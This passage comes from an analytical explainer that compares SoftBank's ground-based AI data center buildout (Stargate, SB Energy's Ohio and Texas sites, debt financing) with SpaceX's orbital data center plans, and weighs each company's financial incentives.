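Rapid progress in AI could also make orbital data centers practical sooner. Better AI might help engineers design lighter satellites, choose materials for radiators and find faults in rockets. It would do less to speed up slow physical steps, such as building launch pads and testing heat shields in flight. But data centers on the ground also depend on slow physical work, such as making turbines and transformers, so it isn't obvious whether orbital or ground-based computing would gain more.

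Cheaper or more efficient models would probably not end the need for computing either, since people have so far responded to better AI by using much more of it.

Son's argument also conflates whether orbital computing will arrive in time to affect who wins in AI with whether it is worth building. It could arrive too late to affect the outcome and still be worth building, because the winners would go on needing computers. Electricity companies kept building power stations long after the early contests in their industry were over. Similarly, a customer who can't get enough power on the ground in 2038 would still have a reason to use orbital computing, even if the AI race had ended in 2035.

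Son himself expects demand to be enormous by then. He later predicted that building AI will cost $5 trillion a year by 2040. At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 105 to 145 gigawatts of new data centers a year, compared with Musk's target of 100 gigawatts a year in orbit.

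## What is SoftBank building instead, and what does each side stand to gain?

By December 2026 SoftBank had planned many gigawatts of data centers, but very little of that capacity was running. Its biggest site, in Ohio, will open in stages from 2028, and SoftBank is borrowing heavily in the meantime. It needs customers who will soon want computing on the ground. SpaceX needs investors to believe in computing in orbit, although it is also planning huge sites on the ground.

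### Stargate and the Ohio campus

In January 2025, Son helped announce Stargate, a program to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 11 to 14 gigawatts. SoftBank initially committed $19 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, or less than 4% of the total.

SoftBank does not own everything in Stargate, so the project's overall progress is a poor measure of how SoftBank is doing. At a site under construction in New Mexico, for example, the chips belong to the software company Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

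SoftBank develops its own American sites through SB Energy, a company it controls. SB Energy applied on 1 September 2026 to sell shares on the Nasdaq. It had 8.8 gigawatts of data centers under contract or construction in Texas and Ohio, plus 5.5 gigawatts of power projects, according to 정 (2026), *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*. One of the Texas sites is a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County with a 15-year lease (AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*).

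The site in Pike County, Ohio, is much larger than the one in Texas. Son told shareholders on 24 June that it would use as much power as ten nuclear reactors produce, according to *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire* (Seo, 2026). That is consistent with the headline of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The first phase is 4.25 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs, and will start up between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI will rent the finished buildings for 20 years. SB Energy's total of 8.8 gigawatts probably leaves out the later phases in Ohio, since 10 gigawatts there and 1.2 in Texas add up to 11.2.

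Son said SoftBank wanted to start building "right now", but most of this computing power is still years away. Data centers in orbit would still lag far behind. Matching the first phase in Ohio would take about 35,000 AI1 satellites, which would take five years to launch even if SpaceX flew Starship 145 times a year and carried nothing else.

SB Energy's revenue suggests that it has little data center capacity running. It took in $139 million in the first half of 2026, up 66.4% from a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). At Bernstein's prices and with Epoch AI's recovery factor, a landlord needs about $2 billion a year in rent to cover the cost of buildings and power equipment for one gigawatt. Even if all of SB Energy's revenue were rent from AI data centers, the annualized total would cover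 only about 0.14 gigawatts.

### Japan, France and Malaysia

SoftBank Corp., which is building in Japan, told shareholders in June that it had installed more than 10,000 GPUs, according to SoftBank's transcript. It described them as one of the country's largest AI computing systems. About 140 AI1 satellites would carry the same number of GPUs, and the first phase in Ohio would have 150 times more.

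The two main Japanese sites are Sakai, whose computing capacity had already sold out, and Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Tomakomai covers 70 hectares and is due to open by March 2027. Miyakawa said SoftBank chose Hokkaido because its cold winters make cooling efficient. At Sakai the company also plans to assemble AI servers and make batteries, because some Japanese customers want domestic equipment for economic security. Miyakawa expects the data centers to start adding to profits this year and to add much more next year.

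SoftBank is also pursuing a large project in France, according to Seo. In November it joined Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, and PETROS, the oil and gas company of the Malaysian state of Sarawak, in a plan to build AI data centers in Malaysia. The three are putting up $1.85 billion and aiming for five gigawatts, according to *SoftBank and Grab seed Malaysia AI data centres with $1.85B* (Sean, 2026). They will release the money only as customers sign contracts, and they have not named a large tenant. Five gigawatts would cost at least $175 billion at Bernstein's price, so the $1.85 billion covers about 1% of the cost.

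Son wants to control the power supply too. He told SoftBank Group's shareholders that Japan was falling behind in data centers and that SoftBank Corp. hoped to become a partner of Tokyo Electric Power, the country's largest utility. He also named power and data centers as the biggest bottlenecks in AI, one day after saying electricity was about 7% of the cost.

The two statements are compatible, but the second shows that Son takes the power shortage seriously. He agrees with Musk about the problem but disagrees about where to find the electricity.

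### The price of hurrying

SoftBank has already lost $3.73 billion competing for that electricity. Its subsidiary Silver Bands 7 ordered generating equipment for American data centers and reserved factory capacity to make it, and had paid $9.48 billion by the end of September 2026. It then changed its purchasing plans, and SoftBank Group booked the loss, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026).

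Of that loss, $2.85 billion was deposits that the suppliers would not refund, or 30 cents of every dollar paid. The rest was the cost of changing or settling contracts. SoftBank could recover some of the loss because the suppliers agreed to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on future orders over ten years.

SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said fierce competition for power equipment had led the company to buy before settling the long-term specifications. He also said SoftBank was still learning by trial and error, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story.

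凤凰网 includes the Ohio project in the loss, while SoftBank said in its presentation that the loss had nothing to do with that site. SoftBank has a reason to protect the reputation of its largest project, but it also knows which orders it canceled. The subsidiary was buying equipment for Ohio and other sites, which may explain the confusion.

Goto's explanation gives a reason to doubt Son's proverb that whoever moves first is sure to win. Ordering early can secure scarce equipment, but it can also leave a company with the wrong machines. A loss of $3.73 billion is about the cost of powering six one-gigawatt sites for a year at Epoch AI's prices.

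### Where the money comes from

Most of SoftBank's spending on AI has gone into shares, not buildings:

| What SoftBank bought | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 13% of OpenAI, by October 2026 | $64.6 billion |
| American power equipment, by September 2026 | $9.48 billion |
| DigitalBridge, a manager of data center and phone tower investments | $3.1 billion |
| New shares in SB Energy, early 2026 | $0.5 billion |

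The table leaves out some construction spending. From April to June 2026, SoftBank added about $4.5 billion of American power and data center assets and $3.8 billion of advance payments for more, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). Some of those advance payments were for the equipment in the table.

SoftBank has financed much of this with debt. In February 2026, it promised OpenAI another $30 billion. It also arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term money. It drew $30 billion and repaid it by mid-September, largely with more debt. The new debt included an $11.87 billion term loan and another $5 billion on a loan backed by its Arm shares, bringing that loan to about $25 billion. SoftBank raised another $7.35 billion in upfront cash by agreeing to sell all its Intel shares later. Separately, it borrowed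 $10 billion against its OpenAI shares.

SoftBank raised $56.5 billion from July to September, more than in any earlier quarter. Its financing costs in those three months more than doubled to ¥462 billion, or over $30 million a day. Some of that was a one-time charge for repaying the bridge loan early, and the total covers the whole group, including the phone business.

That debt is large but still within SoftBank's own limits. The company compares its net debt with the value of its investments and tries to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in a crisis. At the end of September it was 15.9%. If the debt stayed the same, the investments would have to lose 36% of their value to bring the ratio to 25%, and 55% to bring it to 35%. They lost about 14% in the three months to the end of September. SoftBank's own shares had fallen by almost half since early June, according to 凤凰网.

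SoftBank Group told analysts in early 2026 that if the ratio went above 25%, it would pay off debt, sell assets or use loans that only a particular project has to repay. A fall in AI shares would make assets harder to sell just when SoftBank most needed to sell them, because it would lower the value of OpenAI, Arm and the data centers together. The ratings agency S&P has lowered its outlook for SoftBank's credit because of the OpenAI investment, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026). The same article reports that SoftBank's shares lost about 90% of their value within a year of the dot-com peak in February 2000.

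SB Energy also needs outside money. It hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion from its share sale, but the buildings and power equipment for 8.8 gigawatts would cost about $130 billion at Bernstein's prices. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the Ohio assets' residual value, which should make lenders more willing to finance them. Nvidia also plans to buy $3 billion of SB Energy shares, half of them when the company goes public. In October, SB Energy was considering waiting until December or next year to go public, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

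Winning tenants has been expensive too. SB Energy lost $3.2 billion in the first half of the year, probably much of it on warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. SoftBank Group lost ¥453 billion ($2.8 billion) from April to June on warrants that its energy business had granted as incentives in data center leases. The warrants became more costly to honor as the business rose in value.

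### What SoftBank gains from building on the ground

SoftBank profits in two ways if OpenAI gets more computing power quickly. Its stake in OpenAI, worth $99.6 billion at the end of September, could rise in value, and SB Energy would collect rent from OpenAI. If OpenAI struggled, SoftBank could lose on both the shares and the lease. OpenAI is also an investor in SB Energy.

Delay is costly because SoftBank starts paying interest years before it collects rent. If the first phase in Ohio opened a year late, it would pay another year of interest on the money it had put in, while the chips for the site lost value or the tenant looked elsewhere.

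A successful Starmind would be unwelcome to Son for other reasons. OpenAI's lease in Ohio will run until about 2050, long after orbital computing could become cheap, and SB Energy's later tenants might then demand lower rents. Musk's xAI also competes directly with OpenAI. Son therefore has a financial reason to tell investors that orbital data centers will come too late.

Son could also gain from Musk's plan. Arm designs processors and licenses its technology to other chipmakers. The main processors in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks use Arm's architecture. If Kyber Galaxy, the version for SpaceX's satellites, also uses them, SoftBank would probably earn a little through Arm from every rack that Musk puts in orbit. OpenAI would also benefit from cheap computing, wherever it was.

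### What SpaceX gains from a belief in orbit

Orbital data centers were the central promise of SpaceX's June 2026 share sale, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l’un des plus gros parieurs de la tech* (2026), though SpaceX had warned in its S-1 that the business might never be viable.

Nicolas Owens, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, estimated that investors were paying an extra $72 a share for the chance to take part in SpaceX's orbital plans, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Owens wrote that the more likely an investor thought orbital data centers were to compete on cost, the closer a fair valuation came to the offering price. If the whole $72 depended on that outcome, an investor who gave it a 50% chance would have been willing to pay only about $36 of it.

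The $72 is an analyst's estimate, not an observed market figure. Investors could also have paid more than Owens thought sensible because they expected more from Starlink or xAI's models. But if he was even roughly right, Musk has a strong reason to announce early dates for Starmind, because the benefit of a high share price comes immediately, while investors may wait years to learn whether the satellites make money.

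SpaceX depends less on orbital data centers than its publicity suggests. It also rents out data centers on the ground, and in November it announced plans to spend more than $74 billion on two AI campuses. One is a six-gigawatt site in Cochise County, Arizona, and the other is a gas-powered site at Starbase, Texas, where SpaceX builds and launches Starship. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company still needs a county permit, a power contract and a tax vote, and that both projects face public votes on 9 December.

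The Arizona campus alone would supply as much power as 50,000 AI1s, half the number SpaceX must have working by November 2035 to keep its license. Musk and Son therefore disagree mainly about whether it is also worth paying now for what might come after that date.

SpaceX can justify paying for data centers in orbit more easily than SoftBank could, because it could use what it learns from AI1 in its rocket and Starlink businesses. SoftBank would have to hire a rocket company, most likely SpaceX, and would then help finance a competitor of OpenAI. Each company might therefore be making the right choice for itself.

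### Old rivals who do business together

Son and Musk had clashed over money before, in the failed Tesla talks of 2017 and again in 2025, when Musk claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion for Stargate. SoftBank has since raised far more than that, including $56.5 billion in one quarter. But Musk was talking about money already secured in January 2025, and SoftBank borrowed much of what it has spent since then, so his doubts about whether it had the cash were more reasonable than they may look now. They were also self-interested, because Stargate was building computing power for a competitor of xAI.

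The two companies still work together on the Starlink phone service and the launch of SoftBank's laser device. These deals are small compared with the sums at stake in AI, but they give SoftBank a reason to stay on good terms with Musk, which may partly explain why Son praised him before dismissing the plan. Son's criticism went against that interest, because it could only strain the relationship.

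### Who else is betting on orbit?

Nvidia is the company that most clearly gains either way. It is supplying Starmind while also investing in SB Energy and guaranteeing the value of the Ohio assets. The guarantee, of up to $105 billion, is by far its larger known commitment.

Google is also on both sides, with large data centers on the ground and a stake in SpaceX. Its two Suncatcher prototypes are a cheap way for a company of its size to test whether the idea works. Blue Origin has applied for its own constellation, but an application costs little compared with building satellites. China's Three-Body constellation is already flying, but this doesn't show that computing in orbit is profitable.

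Starcloud's investors are taking a different kind of risk because the company has no large ground business to fall back on. The $250 million it raised in August is less than 3% of what SoftBank had paid for power equipment by the end of September.

Sam Altman shares Son's doubts, but OpenAI will rent the Ohio campus and owns part of SB Energy, so his opinion adds little independent support. Jeff Bezos and Sundar Pichai, whose companies would profit from orbital computing, agree with Son about how long it will take but think it is worth starting now.

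### Does it matter who profits?

A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Neither SoftBank's stake in OpenAI nor Musk's stake in SpaceX affects how much heat a radiator gives off, or the roughly 7% of the cost of Epoch AI's model data center that would go to electricity.

Nobody can yet check Musk's launch dates or Son's belief that the first ten or so years will decide the AI race. Each man benefits if investors accept his forecast, and those interests matter more while the forecasts can't be checked. Statements and plans that don't suit their companies' pitches deserve more weight. Miyakawa conceded that Musk would succeed in the end, even though SoftBank is betting on data centers on the ground. Goto admitted that SoftBank had bought power equipment too early, although Son's strategy is to move first. SpaceX sold its shares on the promise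 of data centers in orbit, but it is also planning gigawatts of them in Arizona.
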